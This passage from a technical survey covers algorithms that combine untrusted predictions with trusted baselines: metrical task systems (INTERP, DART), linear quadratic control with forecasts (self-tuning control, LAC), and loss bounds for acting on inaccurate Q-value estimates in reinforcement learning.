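with OFF taken as the optimum. Even perfect predictions give a guarantee of only 9, so a user with a trusted algorithm of ratio 5 gains no better guarantee from this method.

A randomised version gradually shifts probability towards whichever algorithm has cost less. It replaces the factor 9 with 1 + ε but adds a cost of order D/ε, where D is the largest distance between two states. This added cost matters little over a long run with high costs, but it can dominate when following the advice would have cost very little. The guarantee is useless when D has no limit.

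For some task systems, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than linearly in η/OFF. Caching is easier, and an algorithm called Trust&Doubt achieves a ratio that grows only logarithmically in η/OFF and never exceeds order log k. It follows each predicted eviction at first. If a request shows that the eviction was a mistake, the algorithm ignores that advice for a while, and it doubles the waiting time after each further mistake.

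### Why switching cannot beat 3

The factor 9 comes from giving both algorithms equal budgets. In *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022) give the advice much larger budgets than the trusted algorithm. This lowers consistency to 3 + O(ε), while the cost is at most 5 + O(1/ε²) times that of the trusted algorithm. With the constants from their proof, ε = 0.1 gives a consistency of 3.10 and a cost of at most about 3,365 times the trusted algorithm's.

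They also prove that no algorithm which always occupies one of the two positions can have both a consistency below 3 and finite robustness. The 3 comes from going out, back and out again. Suppose the trusted algorithm stays near the start and the advice goes to a point 10 away. An algorithm that follows the advice, retreats, and then has to return to the advised point travels 30, while the advised route is 10 long.

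An adversary can make this happen in a space with many dimensions. Each request fixes one more coordinate at 1 or −1, with the sign chosen so that the trusted algorithm has to move at least 1. The advice moves a distance of √d, directly to a point that meets all these requests, and stays there. An algorithm that follows the trusted one for 3√d requests moves at least 3√d. One that switches to the advice earlier has already moved about √d, and the adversary then stops adding requirements while the advice drifts away in tiny, unnecessary steps. A robust algorithm must eventually abandon this advice and return to the trusted position, about √d away. The adversary then makes the advised point the only allowed one, which forces the algorithm to move another √d. The full proof has further cases with the same outcome.

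The theorem assumes that the trusted algorithm is deterministic and ignores the advice. The ratio approaches 3 only as the number of dimensions grows, and with 10,000 dimensions the construction forces a ratio of about 2.95.

Switching works when the total cost of staying with the trusted algorithm has a known limit. In nested body chasing, each round's allowed region lies inside the previous one. If the first region fits in a ball of radius r, one switch to the trusted algorithm plus all its later movement costs at most r(d + 2). Christianson and colleagues therefore follow the advice until it has cost r(d + 2)/ε and then switch permanently. Switching adds at most ε times the advice's cost, so the consistency is 1 + ε.

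### Standing between the two positions

With convex costs, an algorithm can do better by taking a position between the two. In the line example, if the cost function were convex and zero at both −t and t, it would also be zero at every point between them, so the algorithm could have stayed at 0 and incurred no cost.

INTERP, the first of two interpolating algorithms in the 2022 paper, uses the advised position aₜ, the trusted position rₜ, and positive numbers γ and δ with 2γ + 2δ = ε.

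1. If the trusted algorithm has cost at least δ times as much as the advice so far, move to aₜ.
2. Otherwise, draw a ball around rₜ₋₁ with the algorithm's last position on its surface. If aₜ lies outside the ball, take the nearest point on the surface. If it lies inside, take aₜ itself.
3. From that point, step towards rₜ₋₁ by γ times the advice's latest cost, stopping if it reaches rₜ₋₁.
4. Measure the remaining distance to rₜ₋₁, and move to the point on the segment from rₜ to aₜ that is this far from rₜ, or to aₜ if the segment is shorter.

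When the advice has just incurred a high cost, the algorithm therefore moves towards the trusted position, in steps that are small compared with that cost. Later work on continuous reinforcement learning uses a related idea, projection onto a ball around the baseline action.

With Euclidean distance, INTERP has a consistency of √2 + ε and a robustness of order C/ε². The proof counts the gap between the algorithm and the advice against the algorithm, because the algorithm may have to close it later. When the advice moves, the algorithm may travel sideways around the ball while the gap also widens. In the worst case, the sideways travel and the increase in the gap are like the short sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the advice's move, so their sum is at most √2 times the length of that move. The other terms in the proof add at most ε times the advice's cost.

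The constant depends on the distance measure. It is 3 when distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate, so INTERP has no advantage over switching in that case. With Euclidean distance, ε = 0.1 and γ = δ, the consistency is 1.51 and the bound on robustness is about 1,742C. For convex function chasing in ten dimensions, C = 11, which makes the bound about 19,000. These are upper bounds from a proof, so actual performance may be far better, but they do not guarantee a modest worst-case ratio.

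The second algorithm, BDINTERP, removes the √2 if the advised and trusted positions are never more than D apart. It stays at the same relative position between the two, for instance 30 per cent of the way from the trusted position to the advised one. The movement this requires is at most the same weighted average of the two algorithms' movements, so there is no sideways detour. It then takes a small step towards the trusted position. Its consistency is 1 + ε, and its cost is at most

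D + D/γ + (1 + ε)/δ

times that of the trusted algorithm, which gives a robustness of order CD/ε. The bound assumes that the trusted algorithm costs at least 1 in total, which sets the scale for D. For ε = 0.1 and γ = δ, the factor is 454 when D = 10 and about 41,000 when D = 1,000.

### Near-perfect consistency without a distance limit

After INTERP, it remained open whether consistency could approach 1 when the two positions may drift arbitrarily far apart. Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023), in *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, showed that a consistency of 1 + ε is achievable for every metrical task system, but with a robustness bound that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

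Their algorithm, DART, is at the advised position with probability wₜ and otherwise at the trusted one. When the trusted algorithm's total cost is at least ε/4 times the advice's, DART sets wₜ = 1. Otherwise it lowers the probability:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − [(ε/2)Aₜ + (1 − wₜ₋₁) fₜ(aₜ)] / (2 dist(aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)), but never below 0

where Aₜ is what the advice cost in this round. DART does not toss a fresh coin each round, which would make it jump back and forth. It crosses over only as often as the change in probability requires. Suppose the two positions are 100 apart, ε = 0.1, and the advice has just paid 2, all of it for movement. The probability falls by 0.0005, so the expected cost of crossing is 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of what the advice paid. Because the distance is in the denominator, the expected crossing cost remains small however far apart the positions are.

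The same division makes DART slow to abandon bad advice. Suppose the advice moves directly away from a stationary trusted algorithm, at a cost of 1 per round. After t rounds the distance between them is about t, so the probability of following the advice falls by about ε/(4t) per round. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like log t, so moving all the probability off the advice takes about e^(4/ε) rounds, by which time the advice has incurred a cost of about e^(4/ε).

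Christianson and colleagues prove that a better algorithm could not avoid exponential growth, using points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The algorithm and the advice both start at 1. In round t the only allowed positions are 0 and 2ᵗ, and the advice is always to go to 2ᵗ. Moving to 0 at the start costs 1, and staying there costs nothing as long as 0 remains allowed. But the adversary can make 2ᵗ the only allowed position at any time, and following the advice from the start would then have been best.

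In the first round, both moves cost 1. If the next request requires being at position 2, an algorithm that moved to position 0 with probability q incurs a further expected cost of 2q. Following the advice costs 1, so when ε = 0.1, consistency requires 1 + 2q ≤ 1.1, and q is at most 5 per cent. The same calculation for later rounds shows that q can rise by at most 5 percentage points per round. After ten rounds, the algorithm must therefore still be at position 1,024 with a probability of at least one half. If the adversary never forces a return, the expected cost after 20 rounds is at least about 105,000, compared with an optimum of 1.

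In general, this argument gives a robustness of at least ε × 2^(2/ε) − 1 − ε when 2/ε is a whole number. DART's bound also grows exponentially, so the tradeoff is optimal in that sense, but the exponents differ by a constant factor. For ε = 0.1, DART's proven factor on the trusted algorithm's cost is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Unlike the ski rental frontier, these bounds leave a wide range of possible values for the best achievable robustness at a given ε.

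Convexity alone does not remove the exponential growth. Christianson and colleagues adapt the example to convex function chasing, with distance measured as a weighted sum of coordinate differences, and obtain the same kind of bound. They leave open whether it holds for Euclidean distance.

DART's guarantee improves when the distance between the two algorithms is limited. If they are never more than D apart, DART's cost is at most O(1/ε) times the trusted algorithm's cost plus O(D/ε), and it does not need to know D. In the example above, the distances reach 2^(2/ε), so the added term is also exponential in 1/ε. In the k-server problem, where k vehicles travel to requests, DART improves without a fixed limit. If neither algorithm makes unnecessary moves and all vehicles start together, the distance between the two algorithms' positions is at most k times the optimal cost so far. DART then has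 a robustness of order k/ε with a consistency of 1 + ε.

The paper tested DART on two caching data sets, one of check-ins on a former social network and one of bicycle hire trips in New York. The advice was the true request times with artificial noise added. On the bicycle data, DART slightly outperformed both methods from 2020. On the check-in data, it did better when the noise was small to moderate but worse when it was large, because the older randomised method adjusts its reliance on the advice during a run, while DART's ε is fixed. The distance between two caches cannot exceed the cache size, so these tests provide little evidence about problems where exponential costs could arise.

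### What changes in a Markov decision process

The powers-of-two example carries over to MDPs almost unchanged, as a family of MDPs that are identical until the round in which the return to 2ᵗ becomes compulsory. An agent that does not know which MDP it is in faces the same dilemma. In every member with a compulsory return, the advice is optimal, so the bound holds even when consistency means performance relative to the optimum. Any method for MDPs that guarantees both near-perfect consistency and moderate robustness must therefore assume something that excludes this family, such as a limit on how much harm a few bad steps can do.

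The algorithms are harder to transfer. In a metrical task system, the algorithm sees the cost of every state before it moves, so it can reject a predicted state whose cost is about to be high. An agent in an MDP may know the immediate cost of an action, but the main consequences come later and depend on chance. Errors in a predicted Q-value concern those later consequences, so the agent cannot detect them from the current round's costs.

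In a metrical task system, the algorithm also fully controls its position. It can always move to where the trusted algorithm would be, at a cost equal to the distance. In an MDP, an agent's action determines only the probabilities of the next state, and there may be no way back. A robot that has fallen over cannot return, at any finite cost, to the state in which the baseline policy would have kept it upright. The closest equivalent to D in an MDP is probably the extra cost of starting the baseline from wherever the advice has led, and that cost may be infinite.

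Switching also requires knowing what costs both algorithms would have incurred. This is possible here because the cost functions do not depend on where the algorithm is. In an MDP, the baseline would have visited other states, and the agent doesn't know the costs there unless it has a model. Zhao and colleagues describe a similarly restricted version of metrical task systems, in which the algorithm can consult only one predictor per round and does not see the others' movement-dependent costs.

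Interpolation requires a convex cost at every step, but the long-run cost of an action in an MDP need not be convex. Averaging the actions of two stabilising controllers can even make a stable system unstable, as the earlier example shows. The distance from a trusted action is still useful in control, but only if the dynamics limit how far a small deviation can move the system.

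## Control with untrusted forecasts, from 2021

In a general MDP, an agent may be unable to recover from a bad position. Linear systems with quadratic costs have continuous states and actions, and each action changes the next state, but they are easier because a good feedback rule makes the effect of any single mistake shrink geometrically. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this property in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* to prove what they describe as the first guarantees of consistency and robustness in control, both measured against the optimal cost in hindsight.

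### Planning with forecast disturbances

In linear quadratic control, the state x and the action u are vectors, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

The controller knows the matrices A and B. The disturbance wₜ, such as wind or a change in demand, is unknown in advance, and an adversary may choose it. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in the state and the action, so large deviations from the target and large actions both raise the cost. Without disturbances, the best rule is the linear quadratic regulator, u = −Kx, where K is computed from A, B and the costs.

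Model predictive control adds a forecast. At each step, the controller computes the optimal sequence of actions for the forecast disturbances, takes the first action and discards the rest. It then observes the new state and plans again.

Take a cart whose position x is its distance from a target. It moves by u plus the wind w, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, and each step costs x² + 2u². The regulator is u = −x/2. With forecasts ŵ, the planned action is

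uₜ = −xₜ/2 − ½ (ŵₜ + ½ŵₜ₊₁ + ¼ŵₜ₊₂ + …)

The weight of a forecast gust halves with each further step into the future. Li and colleagues multiply the whole forecast term by a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the controller follows the forecast, and at λ = 0 it is the plain regulator.

Suppose the cart starts at 0 and the wind is always 1. With a correct forecast and λ = 1, the cart stays at 0 and pays 2 per step to hold off the wind, which is optimal. The regulator reacts only after the cart has moved. It lets the cart drift to position 2, where the cost is 4 + 2 = 6 per step. If the forecast is reversed (ŵ = −1) and λ = 1, the controller pushes with the wind until the cart settles at position 4, at a cost of 18 per step. Over a long run, the ratios to the optimal cost are:

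| λ | Final position, correct forecast | Ratio | Final position, reversed forecast | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 2.5 | 4.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 3.5 | 7.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

As in ski rental, each further gain in consistency has a higher price.

### The bound and its limits

The proof rests on an exact formula for the controller's extra cost over the optimum, the sum over all steps of

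ψₜᵀHψₜ

Here H is a fixed matrix that depends on the system, and ψₜ is the weighted sum of the true future disturbances minus λ times the same sum for the forecasts. In the cart example H = 1/4, and ψₜ is 4(1 − λ) under the correct forecast and 4(1 + λ) under the reversed one. From this formula, Li and colleagues derive a competitive ratio of at most

1 + 2‖H‖ × min( λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT )

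where ε is the total squared forecast error with the same weights, W is the same total computed from the forecasts themselves, and C is a constant of the system. When ε = 0, the bound is at most 1 + 2‖H‖(1 − λ)²/C, which falls to 1 at λ = 1. The second expression inside the minimum does not contain ε, so it limits the damage from large errors. For the cart, C can be 1/8. At λ = 0.5 the bound is then 2 for the correct forecast and 6 for the reversed one, close to the true ratios of 1.5 and 5.5.

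However, the robustness part still depends on the forecasts through W/OPT. If the wind is only 0.01 and the forecast is −1, the optimal cost is 0.0002 per step, while a controller with λ = 0.5 has a cost about 1.04 higher, a ratio of about 5,200. A fixed λ above 0 therefore has no worst-case ratio that holds for every forecast, unlike the ski rental rule, whose worst-case ratio is 1 + 1/λ.

Because of the weights in ε, forecasts of equal accuracy can also do very different amounts of harm. If the cart's controller fully trusts a forecast that is always too high by 1, the error adds 4 to the cost of each step. If the error alternates between +1 and −1, successive errors partly cancel and add only 0.44. *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (Lin, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) defines a forecast's "prediction power" as the cost saved by using it as well as possible instead of ignoring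 it. By that measure, a forecast that always has the right size but the wrong sign is as valuable as a correct one, because the controller can be designed to flip the sign.

### Tuning λ from past errors

Li and colleagues first describe a simple rule that seems to avoid the tradeoff. It follows the forecasts until their total observed error exceeds a tiny threshold, then switches permanently to the best forecast-free controller. Its consistency is exactly 1, and as the run gets longer, its robustness approaches the best that any forecast-free controller can have.

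This is impossible in ski rental, where the skier cannot undo a purchase. Here the controller sees each disturbance one step later, so it soon detects a wrong forecast. The harm done by then is limited and fades, while the total cost of the run keeps growing. But the rule is brittle, because the controller also quickly discards a forecast that is always within one per cent of the truth.

Their main algorithm, self-tuning control, recalculates λ at every step. It picks the value that would have minimised the extra cost so far. Since that cost is quadratic in λ, the answer is a least-squares fit:

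λₜ = Σₛ ηₛ(w)ᵀHηₛ(ŵ) / Σₛ ηₛ(ŵ)ᵀHηₛ(ŵ)

where ηₛ(w) is the weighted sum of the disturbances from step s up to the latest one observed, and ηₛ(ŵ) is the same sum for the forecasts. If the wind is steady and the forecast is twice too strong, the formula gives λ = 0.5, which corrects the error completely. If the forecast is reversed, it gives λ = −1, which would also be a perfect correction. However, Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that λ stays between 0 and 1. A controller that stops at 0 simply ignores the reversed forecast and has a ratio of 3.

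Under that assumption, and provided that the forecasts do not fade to nothing, the competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ε/(OPT + Cε) + O((V(w) + V(ŵ))²/OPT)

where V measures how much a sequence varies over time. The middle term levels off at 2‖H‖/C however large the error becomes. Without the last term, the cart's ratio would never exceed 5, even when the forecast is thousands of times too strong.

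The last term weakens the bound. V is the sum, over all time gaps, of the largest difference between two values separated by that gap. It is zero for a steady wind, but if the forecasts contain new random noise at every step, V grows in proportion to the number of steps T. V² then grows like T², while OPT usually grows like T, so the bound becomes useless in a long run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not tight when the variation is high.

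Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulations, all with independent random forecast errors, so the good results come from conditions where the theorem's guarantee is weak. In one, a robot followed a cloud-shaped path that it discovered one step at a time. λ started at 0.3 and converged at each of three noise levels, the highest 100 times the lowest. With a fixed λ, the competitive ratio rose linearly with ε, as the bound predicts. The self-tuning controller stayed close to the best fixed λ at each error level. It also did so for a vehicle-charging station, both with 10 chargers and simulated arrivals and with 52 chargers and one day of real demand. For these two problems, they kept the worst of five random runs, which is a much milder test than an adversary.

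The CartPole experiment used a linear approximation for planning but simulated the true nonlinear physics, with results averaged over 2,000 runs. The self-tuning controller performed close to the best fixed setting when the noise was small and was among the best when it was large. The disturbance was a constant force, which suits the method.

### Mixing in a learned controller

Changing λ in these algorithms never makes the system unstable, because every version uses the same feedback, −Kx, and the forecast only adds a term that does not depend on the current state. Bad forecasts can push the cart to the wrong place, but its state stays bounded as long as the forecasts are bounded.

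This protection disappears when the advice is an action from a black-box policy. The learned policy's action also depends on the state, so averaging it with the regulator's action creates a new feedback rule, which can make the system unstable, as Li and colleagues (2022) proved. This risk does not arise with two stabilising linear rules and a single state variable, as in the cart example, because the stabilising values of K form an interval, and any average of two values in the interval is also in it.

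Some earlier work avoided the problem by requiring the learned controller to stay within a fixed distance of the trusted one. Li and colleagues object that the two may behave quite differently when the state is far from its target, and that if they are already similar there is little to gain from combining them. They instead let the weight on the learned policy change over time, but only downwards. The true system is

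xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + fₜ(xₜ, uₜ)

where fₜ is the unknown nonlinear part of the physics, which is zero at the target. The action is λₜ times the learned policy's action plus (1 − λₜ) times the regulator's. The weight starts at 1 and falls by at least a fixed amount α at each step, until it reaches 0 or the state is exactly at the target. An online rule similar to the least-squares fit can lower it faster when the observed states suggest that the learned policy is poor.

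The stability proof does not need any particular mixture to be stable. With α = 0.01, the learned policy has no influence after at most 100 steps, and the regulator then brings the system to rest by itself. For this to work, fₜ must change slowly enough with the state and action for the regulator to tolerate it. Li and colleagues obtain a bound on the distance from the target of order

(m/g)^t₀ × gᵗ × ‖x₀‖

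where g < 1 is the rate at which the regulator shrinks the distance, t₀ is the step at which the learned policy's influence ends, and m grows with the learned policy's error.

This guarantees that the system eventually comes to rest, but not that it stays close to the target before then. If m/g is 1.5 and the learned policy has influence for 100 steps, the first factor is about 4 × 10¹⁷. With α = 0.1, the influence lasts at most 10 steps and the factor is about 58, but a good learned policy then has less time to help.

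The guarantee on cost applies only when the learned policy's actions are close enough to optimal and the nonlinearity is small. The competitive ratio is then at most the sum of three terms. The first is (1 − λ) times a constant that comes from the regulator, where λ is the final weight on the learned policy. The second grows with the learned policy's error, and the third grows with the nonlinearity and the starting distance. When the learned policy is poor, the stability guarantee still holds, but there is no bound on the competitive ratio. Li and colleagues see this as a basic difference from linear systems.

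The user also cannot choose the final weight λ. A continuous state rarely reaches its target exactly, so the rule as written will usually reduce λ to 0 even when the learned policy is excellent. The method is best suited to tasks such as bringing a pole upright once, where most of the cost comes early.

In the CartPole test, Li and colleagues used four pre-trained policies and gave the regulator masses and lengths that were wrong by about 50 per cent. At large starting angles, two of the learned policies became unstable, while the adaptive mixture brought the system to rest. In the vehicle-charging test, the mixture matched the learned policy on days before the pandemic. On later days its average total reward was 1951.2, 27 per cent higher than the 1540.3 for the learned policy alone.

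### Learning confidence under constraints, 2024 and 2025

Li, Liu and Yue (2024), in *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions*, returned to linear systems with forecasts of unknown quality. They studied disturbances that come from several hidden components, which the forecasts try to predict. Their algorithm, DISC, learns its confidence parameter during the run. They report a near-optimal tradeoff between consistency and robustness that is provably better than a controller can achieve without learning this parameter.

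Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, notes that the DISC analysis needs extra assumptions to keep the confidence parameter stable. Li's method, also called Learning-Augmented Control (LAC), applies to nonlinear systems with constraints. It uses forecasts of unknown parameters of the dynamics, costs or constraints over the next k steps, along with a cautious default value for each parameter, such as zero wind. The controller plans with λ times the forecast plus (1 − λ) times the default, so it mixes the inputs to the plan rather than two finished actions.

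LAC learns λ by gradient descent with a delay, because the controller can score a k-step forecast only after those k steps have passed. At time t, it takes the λ it used at time t − k, computes how the error of that old forecast would have changed with λ, and moves λ a small step in the direction that reduces it. With k = 5, this amounts to five learners taking turns. Their combined loss exceeds that of the best fixed λ by an amount that grows only like √(Tk + k²), so the average excess per step approaches zero as runs get longer.

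This learning guarantee concerns errors in the forecasts. To turn it into a bound on cost, Li needs the planning problem to be well behaved, so that a parameter error several steps ahead has only a small effect on the current action and these effects have a finite sum. The same property made the cart's distant forecasts unimportant. The competitive ratio is then at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ, where ζ has three parts, all divided by the optimal cost. One part reflects the limited planning window and another the cost of learning λ. When k grows like log T and the optimal cost grows in proportion to T, both vanish. The remaining part is proportional to

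E₁E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

where E₁ is the total weighted squared error of the forecasts and E₂ is that of the default values. This expression is never larger than the smaller of the two errors. If E₂ = 100, it is 0.99 when E₁ = 1 and 99 when E₁ = 10,000. The bound therefore approaches 1 for perfect forecasts and stays finite for terrible ones, without the variation term of 2021. But it rises steeply at first because of the square root, and ζ = 0.01 already allows a ratio of 1.21.

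For linear quadratic control, Li also gives a lower bound and concludes that LAC is optimal up to constant factors. This claim needs two qualifications. He states the lower bound for every policy but proves it only for controllers that scale the forecast by a fixed λ. Also, the error term in his linear result is zero for a reversed forecast, because λ = −1 would correct it perfectly. LAC keeps λ between 0 and 1, so with this forecast its ratio in the cart example cannot fall below 3, although the stated upper bound would approach 1.

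The guarantee that LAC always satisfies its constraints also relies on a strong assumption. Any action that keeps the system within its limits for one possible value of the unknown parameters must do so for all of them. This assumption is false for the cart if it has to stay between two walls. An action that would bring it exactly to a wall in still air would take it through the wall in a slight wind.

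Li tested LAC on a simulated robot that had to follow an unknown curve for 200 steps. The forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds of the run. In the middle third, an attack added large errors on two steps out of every five. Ordinary model predictive control became unstable. LAC reduced λ to almost zero during the attack and stayed close to the regulator's performance. Its total cost, 22.9 in normalised units, was the lowest of the methods tested. A separate test, averaged over five runs, used errors of increasing size. Costs stayed low with both LAC and the 2021 self-tuning method but rose sharply with ordinary model predictive control.

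A second attack test used a nonlinear robot arm with one state variable. LAC had smaller cost spikes than the alternatives and a steadier λ than the self-tuning method, which had to use a linear approximation of the arm. The theorem on constraints does not cover this test because, as with the cart between walls, the arm's position had a hard limit and the disturbance was added to it.

Li lists several limits of the method. The controller must eventually receive the true value of every forecast parameter, without noise or gaps. LAC cannot use advice that consists only of an action, and for general nonlinear systems nobody has shown how close its bound is to the best possible.

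It is realistic to observe the true wind a few steps after a forecast, but a prediction about the distant future can't be checked that soon. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, study an algorithm that takes such a prediction as advice, an estimate of the future revenue a grid battery loses for each unit of wear today. The algorithm guarantees a total reward within a chosen factor of what following the advice would earn, and it keeps some protection when the advice is poor. The proof assumes that only accumulated wear links one day to the next. They write that including the battery's charge and temperature as further states would considerably complicate the analysis.

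## What was known by 2021 about wrong value estimates

Predicted Q-values also concern the distant future. Golowich and Moitra note in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021) that they may come from a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong, or from a similar task that an agent learned earlier. Well before 2021, reinforcement learning theorists had asked how much an agent loses by acting on a wrong estimate, and whether it could learn a better one from experience. Most of this work maximizes rewards rather than minimizing costs, so the best action is the one with the largest Q-value.

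### The loss from trusting an estimate

Suppose that Q̃ is within ε of Q* for every state and action, and that the agent follows the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest Q̃. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that its expected total reward from any state is at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

below the optimum. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* have a short proof in two steps. In state s, let a be the optimal action and b the greedy one. The agent chose b, so Q̃(s, b) is at least Q̃(s, a). Each estimate is off by at most ε, which gives

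Q*(s, b) ≥ Q̃(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̃(s, a) − ε ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2ε

One greedy choice followed by optimal behaviour therefore loses at most 2ε. But the agent stays greedy, so it can also lose up to γL from the next state onwards, where L is the largest loss from any state. Hence L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Singh and Yee's main theorem concerns estimates of V*(s), the value of a state under optimal behaviour, and slightly tightens a bound that Bertsekas published in 1987. An agent with only these estimates needs a model of the rewards and transitions to look one step ahead, and its loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The extra γ appears because the errors affect only the next state's value, which the agent discounts. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves a corresponding bound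 of 2Hε for tasks with H steps and no discounting.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100. An error of ε = 0.1 is a thousandth of that range, but the bound allows a loss of 20. An MDP with a single state is enough to reach it. Both actions lead back to the same state:

| Action | Reward per step | Q* | Q̃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Poor | 0.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

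The prediction makes the two actions look equal. If the agent breaks the tie the wrong way, it takes the poor action forever. The small loss at every step adds up, as it did for the delivery robot, and the agent collects 0.8 × 100 = 80 instead of 100.

The greedy policy is smooth but not robust. Its loss is zero when ε is zero and grows at most in proportion to ε, but it has no fallback when the predictions are wrong, so with an arbitrary Q̃ it can be as bad as the worst policy in the MDP. An error of half of one step's reward can be enough to cause this. If the poor action gives a reward of 0 instead of 0.8, its Q-value is 99, and a prediction of 99.5 for both actions can leave the agent with a total reward of zero.

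Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss in value can still fail at its task. Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ = 0.9. The discounted value of success is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much compared with the optimum.

### Errors outside the training data

A learned Q̃ rarely comes with a bound on its largest error. Training usually reduces the average error over the states and actions in the data, and this average can be small even when a few errors are very large.

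Suppose a robot's data contain 10,000 steps, and only one goes through a narrow shortcut near the starting point. The usual route has a true value of 60 and the shortcut a true value of 20. The estimated values are all exact except the shortcut's, which is 70. The average error over the data is 50/10,000 = 0.005. If that were the largest error, the bound for γ = 0.99 would limit the loss to 1. Instead, the greedy robot takes the shortcut at the start of every run and loses 40. Greedy policies tend to make this kind of mistake because they pick the actions that look best, and overestimation makes actions look better.

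An exact formula shows which errors matter. The greedy policy's loss is

E (g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …)

where gₜ is the difference in Q* between the best action and the greedy action in the state at step t. By the argument above, gₜ is at most the sum of the estimate's errors for those two actions. The loss therefore depends on errors in the states that the greedy policy itself visits, and the policy that collected the data may have visited quite different ones. Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, found a benefit in weighting errors by how often the resulting policy visits each state. The difficulty is that the learner does not have that policy until it has the estimate.

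Some theorists, beginning with Munos in 2005, limited the loss using the average error instead of the largest one. To do this, they assumed a limit, called a concentrability coefficient, on how much more often another policy can visit a state than the state appears in the data. In the shortcut example, the first step has 1 per cent of the total discounted weight, while the shortcut makes up 0.01 per cent of the data, a ratio of 100. Multiplying the average error on the data, 0.005, by this ratio gives 0.5 on the new path. Dividing by 1 − γ gives a limit of 50 on the loss, which is above the actual loss of 40.

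*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes the assumption of a finite coefficient as quite limiting. Methods that search directly for a better policy need only a weaker condition, that the starting states cover the states an optimal policy tends to visit. But a learner cannot confirm either condition from its data alone, because the states that would violate it are missing from the data.

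### Good features can still leave the learner searching

An agent with a doubtful Q̃ could ignore it and estimate Q* from its own experience. When there are too many states for a table, the usual approach is to describe each state-action pair by d numbers, φ(s, a), called features. These might come from the last layer of a neural network. If Q*(s, a) is close to the inner product φ(s, a)·θ for some weights θ, the agent only has to find those d weights, however many states there are.

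Du and colleagues proved that this can still require exponentially many samples, even when the learner knows where every action leads and only the rewards are unknown. Their hard case is a binary tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. One leaf has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. After 30 choices there are about a billion leaves, and the learner can do no better than try them one after another.

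Each state has its own feature vector of length 1, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular, with the inner product of any two at most δ in size. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that a space of moderate dimension has room for an enormous number of such vectors. For δ = 0.1, about 17,000 dimensions are enough for a billion of them. If θ, at each level of the tree, is the vector of the state on the path to the prize, its inner product is 1 with that state's vector and within 0.1 of zero with all the others, so it matches the true values to within 0.1. The same features work wherever the prize is, so the learner cannot use them to locate it.

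The theorem covers approximation errors δ of at least order √(H/d). To find a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9, any algorithm needs a number of runs of at least order

min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

The result holds even if the features approximate the Q-function of every policy, not just the optimal one. It also does not depend on an unusual choice of features, because random vectors almost always have the required property.

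Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a distribution mismatch. If someone chose the states to sample and supplied their values, fitting θ would take few samples, but the learner does not know which states to sample. In the tree, advice that points to the right leaf saves up to a billion trials, and a single run confirms it if the learner knows that the prize is 1. If the advice is wrong, it rules out only one leaf, and the learner still has to search the rest.

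### Exponential cost with exact features

Weisz and colleagues proved that the problem remains even when Q* is exactly linear in the features, a question Du and colleagues had left open. In their setting, the learner can try any action in any state of a simulator and must return a good action for a given state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any method that keeps its loss below 9/128 on all such problems needs a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. With discounting, the number is exponential in d.

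The hard case is a game with a huge number of actions, where the same secret action is best in every state. Playing the secret action gives a reward and ends the game. Any other action gives no reward and leads one level deeper into a tree, where the secret action is still available but gives a smaller reward. Repeating an earlier action ends the game without a reward. At the bottom level, the other actions can also give a reward, but with a tiny probability.

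With the constants from the proof, 50 levels and 2,561 features allow about 485 million actions. At the first step, the secret action is worth 0.75 and every other action is worth between 0.33 and 0.5. The learner could easily see this difference if it could observe Q-values, but the simulator returns only immediate rewards and next states. To find the secret action, the learner must either happen to try it or gather information from the bottom level, where each attempt has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a reward. For at least one choice of the secret action, the learner needs at least about 34 million queries on average.

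The features hide the secret action because the actions' vectors are again almost perpendicular. At the bottom of the tree, the differences in value are too small to measure. The part of each feature vector that identifies the action grows by a factor of at least 1.5 with each level towards the top. This growth turns those differences into a gap of at least 0.25 at the first step while keeping Q* exactly linear.

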